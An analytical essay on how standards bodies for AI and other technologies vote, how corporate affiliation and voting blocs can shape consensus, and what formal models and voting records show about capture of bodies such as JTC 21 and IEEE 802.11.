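# Corporate affiliation and technical consensus in AI safety standards bodies

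## How standards bodies vote and whom participants speak for

A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements, test methods or definitions so that different people can make, buy and check things in the same way. Standards specify the dimensions of screw threads and paper, for example, and the Wi-Fi standards allow a phone from one maker to exchange data with a router from another. Following a standard is voluntary by default, but customers write standards into contracts, and legislators sometimes attach legal consequences to them, as the European Union has done for artificial intelligence (AI).

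Standards bodies write and approve standards. Their own staff mostly handle procedure, while committees of outside participants, many of them engineers, write the technical text. Someone else usually pays for the participants' time. A participant's affiliation is whoever employs her or pays for her committee work, and these may be different parties. For example, a consultant can run her own firm while a chipmaker covers her fees and flights. Standards bodies present the standard as expert judgement, but many of the experts work for companies that will gain or lose by what it requires, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a participant is speaking for herself, her employer or her country. Standards bodies have different rules about whom participants should speak for, and they count votes accordingly.

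### From proposal to ballot

The European bodies follow a procedure similar to that of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). The members of ISO and IEC are national standards organisations, known as national bodies. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the stages of the procedure in the Directives that govern their technical committees.

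The committee's P-members, the countries that have signed up for active work, vote on each proposed project. It goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting agree and at least five of them (four in a small committee) promise to nominate experts. The committee then assigns the work to a working group of experts, who revise working drafts until they reach consensus. The resulting committee draft goes out for at least eight weeks of comments, and the committee must respond to every one. All national bodies, including those that took no part in the committee, may then vote on an enquiry draft over twelve weeks. A final draft follows, with a six-week vote. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the final draft stage within 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year.

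National bodies can influence the text until the final draft. A country that dislikes that draft can only vote against it and give technical reasons, because the rules allow no further technical changes. The people who write the early drafts therefore have a large say in what countries vote on, even though they have no vote in the final ballot.

### Consensus, and who declares it

Most standards bodies aim to decide by consensus, which they distinguish from unanimity. ISO/IEC define consensus as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, and a process that tries to consider every view and reconcile conflicting arguments. *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), repeats this wording and defines unanimity separately as the absence of negative votes.

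This definition leaves a lot to the committee's leadership, which under the ISO/IEC Directives decides case by case which interests count as concerned and whether an objection comes from an important part of them. Objectors have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto, and the leadership may record an unresolved objection and carry on. If doubt remains about a revised committee draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle it. The chair must act "in a purely international capacity", setting aside any national position, but the clause does not mention the position of the chair's employer.

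The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, looks for rough consensus instead of holding formal votes. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. Once the group has weighed a technical objection and given a reason for going ahead anyway, the chair may declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees. If nobody has answered the objection, there is no consensus, however many people approve. In Resnick's example, a few participants warn on the mailing list that a protocol would congest the network, and nobody replies. The chair cannot declare consensus even if a hundred people then write in to call the document ready. Resnick also rejects deals in which two camps drop their objections to each other's proposals, because the text then contains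 two unsolved problems.

In Resnick's reverse case, one of the half a dozen active experts in a small working group wants an algorithm that runs especially well on their own hardware. The others consider it but prefer the established one, because a new algorithm carries risks. The objector then recruits a hundred new participants, mostly colleagues from the same company, who all post messages in support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no answer. Resnick thinks the chair may still declare rough consensus, five against a hundred, because the group has dealt with the objection and the newcomers have added nothing to it.

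Packing a meeting with supporters is pointless if nobody decides by counting people. But this protection depends on the chair's judgment, and Resnick admits that the decision would probably be the hardest a chair could face and that an appeals body would struggle to sort it out. He wrote partly because he thought the IETF was moving away from this practice, with more and more of its decisions "indistinguishable from voting".

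### People as members

Under individual voting, each person has one vote and the body expects them to use their own judgement. The IETF applies the same principle but does not vote. It has no members, and anyone can take part by joining a working group's mailing list. More than 7,000 people take part in some way each year. The IETF treats all of them as volunteers and expects them to act as individuals, "including those paid to participate". In slides for newcomers, under the heading "People not Companies", it explains that the strength of the technical argument decides how others receive an idea, and that backing from several companies does not help a proposal. Participants' employers are still visible, however. Resnick's document lists his, the chipmaker Qualcomm, next to his name on the first page.

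IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, holds votes. In its 802.11 working group, which writes the Wi-Fi standard, membership belongs to an individual, not an organisation, and is non-transferable, according to the group's *About 802.11 and How To Participate*. A company whose engineer leaves therefore cannot hand the vote to a colleague. To earn a vote, a newcomer must attend two of the group's week-long sessions, at least one of them a plenary, and be present for at least 75% of the normal meeting slots at each. The newcomer then receives the vote on attending the next plenary. To keep it, a member must attend two of the last four plenaries (one interim session may stand in for a plenary) and return a valid ballot in two of the last three ballot series.

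There are six such sessions a year, each with a registration fee. The attendance rule presumably exists so that voters know the work. But few engineers would pay for all that travel themselves, so the rule favours people whose employers will send them.

A task group prepares a draft, and the whole working group votes on it by letter ballot. The draft needs more than 75% approval to move on to further rounds, which cover only changed text and text affected by the changes. A second pool of voters, mainly from the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the part of IEEE that governs standards, then follows the same process, again with a 75% threshold. Under IEEE 802.11's *WG Ballot Instructions*, each voter enters an affiliation along with the vote, and anyone who votes to disapprove must give specific reasons and enough detail for the group to see what would change their mind.

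### Affiliation and dominance at IEEE

In IEEE SA's individual process, votes belong to people, so many voters may work for the same company. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* require these participants to act on their qualifications and experience, and to disclose every affiliation. A participant is affiliated with anyone who gives money or other material support for her part in a given piece of IEEE standards work. Her employer counts, and so does any party that has asked for, paid for or sponsored her involvement, whether directly or indirectly. Participants must disclose an affiliation even if a confidentiality agreement covers it, and anyone who leaves one out may lose the right to take part. An employer that pays for an individual's participation must itself follow IEEE's codes and policies.

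IEEE uses "dominance" to mean one interest exercising undue influence over a committee. In the usual definition, that influence comes from "superior leverage, strength, or representation" and prevents other viewpoints from getting a fair hearing. An alternative definition covers a party strong enough to hinder the work, so dominance includes obstruction as well as pushing a text through. A standards committee that suspects dominance must report it to the IEEE SA Standards Board, which decides. The default remedy is to count the votes of everyone affiliated with the dominating party as a single vote. The rule has led to disputes inside IEEE.

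The definition of affiliation is also harder to apply than it looks. In April 2017 the executive committee that oversees 802.11 discussed by e-mail whether belonging to a special interest group, an industry club where companies can refine proposals before a standards meeting, amounts to an affiliation. Adrian Stephens, who chaired 802.11, read the bylaw literally and wrote that it does not, unless the club supports the participant with money or other resources. He joked that if every influence counted, he would have to declare his second-grade maths class. A participant who signed only as Geoff replied in *Possible Signs of Dominance action* (2017) that this missed the point. An employer's membership of the club may bind its staff to a position, a confidentiality agreement may conceal that, and the members' combined financial power could distort the affiliation data even if the club itself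 pays nobody. Geoff's argument seems stronger, because the definition covers a sponsor who buys a participant's ticket but can miss an agreement between several employers who each pay for their own engineers.

IEEE's guidance is also inconsistent about whether participants must disclose their employers. IEEE 802.11's *Working Group Members* publicly lists members with their affiliations, which is more than most standards bodies offer. According to a note on the same page, IEEE SA's policies contain no specific requirement to disclose one's employer, but the bylaws do require it, because the employer is part of the definition of affiliation.

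### Companies as members

IEEE SA also runs projects by company voting, which it calls the entity process. Corporations, partnerships, government agencies and universities can join, and each sends a representative who openly speaks for it and may act on its instructions. The rules are meant to prevent one organisation from holding two seats. Each representative declares that no other member knowingly represents the organisation's interests, and that the organisation is not knowingly paying for anyone else's participation in order to influence the vote. A corporation does not qualify as a separate member if another entity controls it, meaning that the entity holds more than half of its ownership or of the power to choose its board.

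Companies join ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, directly. DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a trade association for the digital industry, contrasts this with the national delegations of the other European bodies and partly credits it for ETSI's success. Members do not have equal numbers of votes. Small Business Standards (SBS, 2024), which represents small firms in European standardisation, put such firms at around a quarter of ETSI's membership, with a combined vote no larger than that of the three members with the most votes, all non-European. Each association is arguing for its own members. The European Commission, which has less of a stake, complained in 2022 that ETSI's rules gave certain corporate interests uneven voting power.

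3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, is broadly similar. *The shape of the IETF*, an online introduction, describes 3GPP as a partnership of organisations with member companies and delegates, and the IETF as its opposite.

Company voting makes influence easier to study because the company's name is on each vote. Under individual voting, an observer has to work out each voter's company from disclosures, which are only as complete as the participants make them.

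### Countries as members

Under national voting, each country's standards organisation votes after consulting its own members. ISO and IEC give each country one vote in their joint committees, including SC 42, the subcommittee that writes international AI standards. A final draft passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members (P-members) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

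The one-quarter limit is often the harder test. If only P-members vote, the limit means that a draft needs at least 75% of them in favour. The two-thirds rule becomes the stricter one when many other countries vote yes. For example, if 24 P-members and 12 other countries vote, and all 12 are in favour, the draft passes with eight P-members against it but fails with nine.

Countries cast the final votes on ISO/IEC standards through their national bodies, but experts in working groups do the drafting. National bodies appoint these experts individually, and the experts "act in a personal capacity", not as official representatives of the body that appointed them. This rule does not cover employers, so an engineer who spends a week arguing for her company's method has not broken it. The ISO/IEC Directives also recommend that experts keep in close contact with their national body. Some participants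 are official representatives, sent by certain outside organisations in liaison with the group.

European rules are much the same. The internal regulations that CEN shares with its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, restrict working groups to individual experts who serve in a personal capacity (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). These experts are also expected to be aware of national positions, to reduce the risk that countries reject the draft later. In the technical committee, one level up, delegates must convey a national point of view that takes account of all interests affected. Each country has a single common delegation to JTC 21, the joint committee that writes European AI standards.

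National organisations usually decide their positions in their own committees, where companies, universities and public authorities can all have seats. A company can therefore still influence the vote, but its influence is harder to see because the ballot shows only the country's name.

Unlike ISO and IEC, the European bodies weight their votes when they approve a standard. CEN requires at least 55% of the votes cast, from countries that together have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A few populous countries with more than 35% of that population can therefore block a draft that all the others support. CENELEC requires a simple majority and at least 71% of the votes under its own weightings. A draft from JTC 21 follows the procedure of whichever organisation leads that project.

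Votes on standards that the Commission has requested are counted in two ways, once across all members and once across only the members from the European Economic Area (EEA), which comprises the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. If a draft passes only the EEA count, CEN-CENELEC adopt it. If it passes only the count of all members, the technical board of the lead organisation discusses the matter, and if the board cannot reach consensus, the EEA members decide by weighted vote.

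The arrangement follows an amendment to EU law. CEN-CENELEC (2023) announced that from 9 July 2023 only these countries' national bodies would take certain key decisions. ETSI (2022) had welcomed a stronger role for national bodies in accepting or refusing the Commission's requests, but insisted that the change should not affect international stakeholders' part in preparing standards.

The main rules, body by body:

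| Body | Who may join | Who votes | Approval threshold | Disclosure of affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone; there is no membership | Nobody; the chair judges rough consensus | No technical objection left unanswered | Not a condition for joining a mailing list |
| IEEE 802.11 (individual voting) | Anyone who attends and pays the session fee | Individuals who have earned a vote by attendance | 75% in the working group, and 75% again in the IEEE SA ballot | Compulsory, with each vote; the group publishes a list |
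| IEEE entity projects (company voting) | Companies, agencies and universities that are entity members of IEEE SA | Member organisations, through a representative | 75% of the IEEE SA Standards Board members present, as for every IEEE standard | Compulsory; the representative acts for a named organisation |
| ETSI (company voting) | Companies and other organisations, directly | Members, with unequal numbers of votes | Weighted vote of the members | The member is the organisation itself |
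| ISO/IEC, including SC 42 (national voting) | Experts whom a national body or liaison organisation appoints | National bodies, one vote per country | Two-thirds of P-members' votes, and at most a quarter of all votes negative | The working-group rule covers the appointing body only, not the employer |
| CEN-CENELEC, including JTC 21 (national voting) | Experts whom a national body or observer organisation appoints | National bodies, with weighted votes; two counts for standards the Commission requested | CEN: 55% of votes and 65% of population. CENELEC: simple majority and 71% of weighted votes | The online platform shows only the appointing national body |

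The AI committees compare worst with Wi-Fi on disclosure. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and did not get them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up the group's complaint in September 2025. The European Commission replied that the committee's online platform shows which national organisation appointed an expert but no other affiliation. The code of conduct also bars participants who use information from outside the official minutes from revealing the identity or affiliation of others without their consent. There may be good reasons for this, since people speak more freely in private, but anyone who wants to know who employs JTC 21's experts has to depend on voluntary surveys and outside research.

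### Why AI standards carry legal weight

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards covering the requirements in Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, and it amended the request in 2025. European standards written at the Commission's request are called harmonised standards. Once the Commission has assessed a harmonised standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. The Commission regards drafting as a matter for the standards organisations and accepts that it may not interfere with technical content as long as the standard fits the law. Member states or the European Parliament can object after citation. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, it had not yet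 cited any standard for the AI Act. International drafts can take the same route, because CEN-CENELEC have given JTC 21 the job of adopting suitable standards from SC 42 as well as writing its own. The wording a working group agrees on can therefore determine what a company has to do to comply with European law.

### Capture and technical quality

Company influence raises two concerns that are often confused, capture and poor technical quality. Capture means that a committee's output serves some participants' interests at the expense of the standard's stated purpose. Technical quality means that a standard is correct, precise, testable and sufficient for its purpose. Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, for example, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and results should allow an objective check against the law.

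A standard's quality also depends on what it is used for. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management because the standard and the Act start from different ideas of risk. The Commission could reach that conclusion without finding fault with the standard on its own terms.

A committee full of company staff can write a good standard. Engineers from rival router makers, for example, all need their products to exchange data, which is the standard's purpose, and they know more than anyone about what works. The Commission defended industry's place in JTC 21 partly on these grounds, arguing that the work needs highly technical people and industry experience. An independent committee can still write a bad standard if it rushes, doesn't understand how products are built, or trades objections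 in the way Resnick warned about.

Capture can also be hard to spot in a well-drafted standard. Suppose that a standard for testing AI systems specifies precisely how to measure accuracy, with reproducible tests, but lets the developer choose the pass mark. Each clause would be correct and testable, yet the standard would fall short if its purpose were to keep inaccurate systems off the market. Developers might have left the pass mark open to protect themselves, or the committee might have sincerely believed that no single mark suits every use. A list of committee members would show only that there was an opportunity for capture. Showing capture itself would require evidence that the standard falls short of its purpose and that some participants' interests are the reason.

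The rule books also do not show how people behave. IEEE SA's remedy for dominance makes sense only if individuals sometimes vote with their employer, whatever the bylaws require. CEN's committee on intelligent transport systems, TC 278, works under the same personal-capacity rule as JTC 21, yet its *How we work* describes the experts in its working groups as "representatives of national stakeholders". An engineer who joined on that understanding could reasonably act as a representative.

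## What formal models predict when companies hold blocs of votes

Colleagues may vote the same way without being told to. Five engineers from one chipmaker might agree because the company hired people with similar views, because they have read the same internal test results, because their promotions depend on pleasing the same managers, or because one of those managers told them how to vote. The reason matters because agreement based on good test data can improve a committee's decision, while votes cast under instruction add only the employer's preference.

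Observers usually see how people vote but not why. However, the four explanations predict different behaviour when a person changes employer, when the ballot is secret, and when the employer has nothing to gain or lose.

| Why colleagues agree | After one of them changes employer | Under a secret ballot | When the employer has no stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hired people with similar views | She votes as before | They still agree | They still agree |
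| They share information | Her votes drift towards those of her new colleagues | They still agree | They still agree if they have seen the same evidence |
| Their careers depend on it | Her votes follow the new employer's interest, perhaps before she leaves | Agreement weakens | Agreement disappears |
| The company instructs them | Her votes switch at once | Agreement weakens if the employer cannot check | Agreement disappears |

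Real cases do not fit the table neatly. An engineer who has changed her mind may move to a company that agrees with her, so her votes change when her job does even though the job did not cause the change. Shared information is also hard to separate from stakes, because a company has little reason to run tests on questions that do not affect it. Career incentives and employer instructions predict almost the same votes. If colleagues vote the same way on an obscure clause whose commercial effect an engineer could not work out alone, somebody probably told them how to vote, though an e-mail containing the instruction would be much better evidence.

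### Does a secret ballot help?

Secret ballots can protect a committee from outside pressure. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes three neighbours voting on a developer's offer for land they own together. The sale needs two votes and would leave all three worse off. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote decides the outcome. Each neighbour then does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the land for three pennies in bribes. This works only if the developer can see individual votes. Under a secret ballot, the developer can pay only for the result and has to compensate two neighbours in full.

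A company could rarely copy this trick in a standards committee, because it would have to make deals with its rivals' staff. But an employer, like the developer, cannot reward or punish a vote it cannot see.

Public voting has advantages too. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, model members who lean towards one option, differ in competence and want to look competent. When votes are public, members who know the right answer have a reason to vote for it instead of following their bias, but members who don't know have a reason to guess, because abstaining would make them look ignorant. Public voting therefore leads to better decisions when biases are large, and secret voting when they are small. Mattozzi and Nakaguma's laboratory results mostly matched these predictions.

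Because biases in standards committees are often large, open votes seem better if the audience rewards correct votes, as it does in this model. If an employer rewards loyalty instead, open votes would strengthen the bias. The net effect depends on whether an engineer worries more about her reputation with other engineers or with her manager.

Figure skating offers a real-world test, although its judging panels are very different from standards committees. After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union hid which judge had given which mark. Zitzewitz's *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* found that the advantage of having a judge from one's own country then rose slightly. Judges may have sincerely preferred their compatriots, which secrecy would not change, or secrecy may have stopped outsiders from catching deals that insiders could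 still make. A bloc's survival under a secret ballot therefore does not prove that its members sincerely agree.

### A committee of fifteen

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, can be used to estimate how much accuracy a committee loses when some members vote as a bloc. It applies to votes between two options, one of which is correct regardless of the result. If the voters are independent and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out these assumptions and several ways to relax them.

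Take fifteen members who must choose between two test methods, one of which really is better. Each picks the better one 70% of the time, nobody abstains, and eight votes decide. The committee is right if at least eight members are right:

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{15-k}\approx 0.95$$

Now suppose that five members work for one company and always vote together, and that their joint choice is also right 70% of the time. When the bloc is right, the committee needs only three correct votes from the other ten members, and it gets them 99.8% of the time. When the bloc is wrong, it needs eight, which happens 38.3% of the time. So the committee is right with probability

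$$0.7\times 0.998+0.3\times 0.383\approx 0.81$$

On a 15-member committee, a bloc of eight is a majority by itself, so the other seven members' votes cannot change the outcome. The committee is then right 70% of the time, the same as a single engineer.

The loss in this example comes entirely from replacing several separate judgements with one, since all the members are honest and equally competent. The loss is greater if the bloc of five always backs its employer's option. When that option is the better one, the committee almost always chooses it. When it is the worse one, at least eight of the other ten members must vote against it, so the committee is right only 38% of the time. If the employer's option is the better one half the time, the committee is right about 69% of the time overall.

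IEEE's remedy for dominance would count the five votes as one, leaving eleven votes and a majority of six. By the same arithmetic, if the bloc is right 70% of the time, the committee's chance of choosing the better option rises from 81% to 92%. If the bloc always backs its employer and the employer's option is the worse one, the chance rises from 38% to 85%.

A bloc lowers a committee's accuracy much less when its members don't always vote together. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, studies a standard model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise uses her own judgement. If the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between two voters' choices is the square of that probability. The votes of colleagues who copy their manager half the time therefore have a correlation of only 0.25, and five such colleagues would lower the accuracy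 of the committee of fifteen from 95% to about 92%.

A leader whom everybody copies is more dangerous. In a very large committee whose members are each right 70% of the time when they vote independently, the majority repeats the leader's mistakes once each member copies the leader more than about 29% of the time. Above that rate, fewer than half of the members vote correctly when the leader is wrong. One widely trusted company expert could have this effect even with no colleagues on the committee.

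Many standards bodies require more than a simple majority, which makes it easier for a bloc to stop a draft than to push one through. Under a 75% threshold, a draft needs twelve of the fifteen votes. Four members are enough to block it, so a bloc of five can stop any draft, however good. To pass a bad draft, the same bloc needs seven of the other ten members. If each of them wrongly supports it 30% of the time, this happens about 1% of the time. Even without a bloc, fifteen independent members would approve a good draft only about 30% of the time on the first ballot, although real committees then revise the text and vote again.

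Levy (2007) finds in *Decision Making in Committees* that when votes are secret and members care about their careers, a supermajority rule also makes them vote against reforms more often.

All these percentages are rough, and the ranking of the cases is more trustworthy than the numbers. Even the 95% is probably too high, because members of a real committee read the same papers and hear the same presentations, so their errors overlap even without company influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, misleading shared evidence can make even a huge group wrong. The assumption that voters are equally competent matters less in large groups. If independent voters' average competence is above one half, their majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, according to the literature review in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026).

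### Consensus as a waiting contest

A bloc that can stop a draft but not pass one has a reason to wait. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models this as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose from delay until one gives up.

Two sponsors each have a proposal, and each knows only the quality of its own. They cannot pay each other or merge the proposals, and neither earns anything until one concedes. The winner then receives W times the quality of the adopted proposal, and the loser receives L times that quality. W is larger than L because the winner may hold patents or have products in development. Farrell and Simcoe measure this vested interest as v = (W − L)/L, so v is 1 if winning is worth twice as much as losing.

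A sponsor that concedes must accept the rival's proposal, so it benefits from the quality of its own only if it holds out and wins. Sponsors of good proposals are therefore willing to wait longer, and the one with the weaker proposal gives way first. The longer a rival holds out, the better its proposal probably is, which makes accepting it less painful.

In the model's symmetric equilibrium, where both sponsors follow the same strategy, the better proposal always wins, but only after a delay that grows with vested interest, v. Without any vested interest, the sponsor of the weaker proposal would concede immediately.

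An example shows when the price is too high. Let quality be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An immediate coin toss between the two proposals gives an average quality of 0.5, and an immediate choice of the better one would give 0.67. Applying Farrell and Simcoe's equilibrium to this case, the value of the war of attrition, after discounting for delay, is

$$\int_0^1 (1-q^2)^{v+1}\,dq$$

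If winning is worth twice as much as losing, this comes to 0.53, slightly better than tossing a coin. If winning is worth three times as much, it comes to 0.46, and an immediate coin toss would have been better for the committee. When both proposals are good, their sponsors fight for a long time over a small difference.

A neutral participant can improve on both methods, even without knowing which proposal is better, by letting the sponsors wait for a while and then picking a proposal at random. Waiting helps at first because weak proposals drop out. Later, both remaining proposals are probably good, and waiting longer reveals little. In the example with winning worth three times as much, she should step in once the sponsor of any proposal with a quality below 0.2 would have conceded. That takes about ten months if the sponsors discount the future at 10% a year. The result is worth 0.55.

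The sponsor of a weak proposal gives up before the coin toss because a rival still holding out at that point probably has a much better proposal, and the loser's share of that proposal is worth more to the sponsor than winning with its own.

The neutral participant could be a user representative with the deciding vote, a large customer that chooses one technology, or a government that sets a deadline, rather than someone who tosses a coin. A deadline that only ends the project, like ISO and IEC's 36-month limit, has less force if the same companies can start again.

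The neutral party must be neutral in fact, though. Farrell and Simcoe warn that a rule accepting any proposal with two votes would be easy to manipulate, because coalitions back the competing proposals. The apparently neutral voter could be a consultant whom a sponsor secretly pays, so the remedy depends on full disclosure of affiliations.

The model also assumes that willingness to wait reflects only the quality of the proposal. Farrell and Simcoe note that small companies often need a standard sooner than large ones. Waiting may therefore favour the large company's proposal over a better one. There is often another equilibrium, in which one sponsor never concedes and the other gives way at once, so delay no longer favours the better proposal. This could happen if everyone expects a dominant firm to set the standard, as may once have been the case with IBM and AT&T.

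Simcoe's separate work on the IETF links vested interest to slower decisions, and an IEEE committee on short-range wireless disbanded after three years of deadlock. The model therefore seems right about delay. It is harder to check whether delay selects better technology in practice, because nobody observes the quality of the proposals that lost.

Farrell and Simcoe suggest reducing vested interest directly. A standards body can require companies to license their patents on reasonable terms, which reduces what the winner gains, or it can start work before companies have products to protect. It can also end the dispute by including both sides' preferred methods as options, as happened with X.25, an early standard for data networks. However, two products that follow the standard may then fail to work together. A fast consensus can therefore be a sign of poor technical quality, and a slow process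 may have separated good proposals from bad.

### Choosing a friendly standards body

Companies can also influence the outcome before any committee meets, by choosing which standards body to take a proposal to. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, study a sponsor that needs an endorsement to persuade users. Standards bodies differ in how much they care about the sponsor's profit compared with the users' benefit. A body that favors the sponsor is more likely to endorse the proposal, but its endorsement persuades fewer users.

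*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) sets out the model in three steps. The sponsor of a proposed standard picks a standards body and decides what to concede to users, such as cheap patent licences. The body examines the proposal, learns its quality and decides whether to endorse it. The users, who cannot see the quality, then decide whether to adopt the standard.

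Suppose that the hidden quality is worth between 0 and 100 points to users, with every value equally likely, and that users give up 60 points to adopt a proposal. A body that cared only about users would endorse the 40% of proposals worth more than 60. Users would still follow a body that endorsed everything above 20, because the average endorsed proposal would be worth 60 points, just enough to make up for what they give up. This looser standard doubles the sponsor's chance of success to 80%, but half of the endorsed proposals leave users worse off.

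The sponsor gains nothing from a friendlier body than this, because users would ignore its endorsement. If adoption costs users 80 points, the body must reject every proposal below 60 for its endorsement to persuade them. The model therefore predicts that sponsors of weak proposals choose strict bodies and make larger concessions, while sponsors of strong proposals can choose friendly ones.

The evidence partly supports this. Chiao and colleagues collected the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies and found that those more oriented towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them. The relationship was weaker where sponsors had few alternative bodies. The data cover the bodies' patent rules, not the quality of individual standards, so they are better evidence that sponsors sort themselves between bodies than for any claim about harm to users.

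Users have some protection in this model because they know how friendly each body is and discount its endorsement accordingly. They cannot do this properly if they cannot find out who pays the experts. The protection is also weaker when a standard has legal force, because a manufacturer may follow a harmonised European standard to gain the presumption of conformity even if it doubts the standard is any good.

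In Lerner and Tirole's model, regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and partial regulation makes things worse for attractive ones. But the users in their model choose standards for their own benefit, while a safety standard often protects people who don't choose it, such as job applicants screened by a company's AI system.

### Should companies be in the room?

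The best argument for company participation, which the Commission made for JTC 21, is that the work needs industry's knowledge. Some of that knowledge is private, such as companies' own test results. Companies also pay for their own participation. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a medium to large company using standards spends about 50,000 US dollars a year on each standards body it joins. Few people without a stake would pay that, so excluding interested companies could leave a committee short of both expertise and members.

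Companies also bring a commitment to adopt the standard. A standard for connecting products is of little use unless many manufacturers adopt it. Simcoe (2013), in *Governing the Anti-commons*, attributes part of USB's success to its original sponsors, which included Compaq, Intel, IBM and Microsoft, because other manufacturers could see from the start that important companies would support it. This argument is weaker for a safety standard, which can be useful even if the companies it restrains dislike it.

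The jury example helps separate the value of a company's knowledge from the value of its votes. Without the bloc of five, the other ten members would be right about 90% of the time if they settled ties by coin toss. Adding five members who always vote together improves on this only if the bloc is right more than about 84% of the time. Private test data might make a company that reliable, but one well-prepared engineer could present the data to the committee and let everyone else vote on it, so the company would not need five votes to share what it knows.

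The company may prefer to withhold its data or show only the favourable part. Name Correa and Yildirim (2021), in *Biased experts, majority rule, and the optimal composition of committee*, consider experts who know their own evaluation privately and give it too much weight. In their model, someone appointing the committee should accept the most biased experts under intermediate majority rules and less biased ones under more extreme rules. Zero bias is therefore not the ideal for every committee. But standards bodies such as IEEE and the IETF mostly take whoever turns up rather than appointing a balanced panel.

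Adding members to a committee protects it less when companies can choose who joins. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) shows that extra members can deter capture even if they know nothing new, because an outsider has to bribe each of them. In its model, a neutral authority picks the members and every member must approve. In an open committee, the interested company can send the extra members itself, like the hundred newcomers in Resnick's example. Growth then makes capture easier unless somebody checks affiliations or the committee stops deciding by the number of supporters.

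### What the models cannot show

None of these models shows how often colleagues vote together, or why. The jury calculation assumes a bloc and works out its effects, and the war of attrition assumes a level of vested interest that nobody has measured directly. If the five engineers agreed because they had all read the same excellent tests, their ballots would look the same as if they had voted under instruction, but the right response would be to publish the tests.

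The models begin with finished proposals, so they leave out the drafters' influence, including the power to keep a third option from being considered. They also assume that one proposal is better than another and that everyone could in principle recognise this. That assumption is reasonable when a committee is deciding whether two radios can exchange data, but less so when it is deciding how many errors an AI system may make before it is too dangerous to sell. On that question, an engineer and her employer may disagree with the rest of the committee about what the standard is for.

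## Voting records: do colleagues vote together?

Voting records can show whether blocs exist, but few standards bodies keep suitable records, because national ballots do not identify the companies involved and the IETF does not vote. The useful evidence comes from a body where companies vote, for which researchers have analysed thousands of votes, and from IEEE, where individuals vote and complaints have led officials to examine who voted how.

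### Company votes in a computing committee

Ranganathan and Rosenkopf (2014), in *Do Ties Really Bind?*, studied 9,120 votes that 135 companies cast in 241 ballots between 1994 and 2008. The ballots took place in three subcommittees of the International Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a US body. These subcommittees write standards for connecting computers to disks and other peripherals. Each company had one vote, whatever its size, and could vote yes, abstain, vote yes with comments or vote no. Ranganathan and Rosenkopf treated everything except a plain yes as some degree of opposition, because the committee had to deal with objections before a standard could advance, even one that already had the majority it needed.

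One study tested whether a company's business ties predicted its votes, using 3,365 alliance ties between member companies collected from news reports. About 38% were agreements to develop new technology, such as a plan by IBM, Siemens and Toshiba to design memory chips together. The rest were agreements to sell or combine existing products, as when Seagate packaged its disk drives with Adaptec's controllers. For a company with many research partners, a new standard probably builds on what it already knows. A company with many commercial partners has spent money making its products work with theirs, and a common standard gives its rivals the same compatibility without that expense.

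The votes fitted this reasoning. A one-unit rise in a company's centrality in the research network cut its odds of voting anything other than a plain yes by 41%, while a one-unit rise in the commercial network multiplied them by 1.85. For a company that withholds a plain yes on 20% of ballots, the first change would lower that share to about 13% and the second would raise it to about 32%. One unit is a large change, equal to about two standard deviations in the research network and 1.3 in the commercial one. A company central in the commercial network and marginal in the research network was about three times as likely to withhold a plain yes as a company in the opposite position.

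The result for research ties depends on the statistical model. In the raw data, companies with more research ties opposed standards slightly more often, and this relationship reversed only after Ranganathan and Rosenkopf controlled for stable differences between companies and factors such as size. Companies with many ties of one kind also tended to have many of the other (correlation 0.84), which makes the two effects hard to separate. A second measure of research position, based on patent citations, gave the same pattern, so the finding is probably not an artifact of the alliance data.

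Business ties also accounted for little of the variation in votes. When Ranganathan and Rosenkopf added the network measures, the model's pseudo-R², a rough index of fit, rose only from 0.095 to 0.097. Some of what they counted as opposition may have been helpful, since an engineer who has found a mistake can vote yes with comments.

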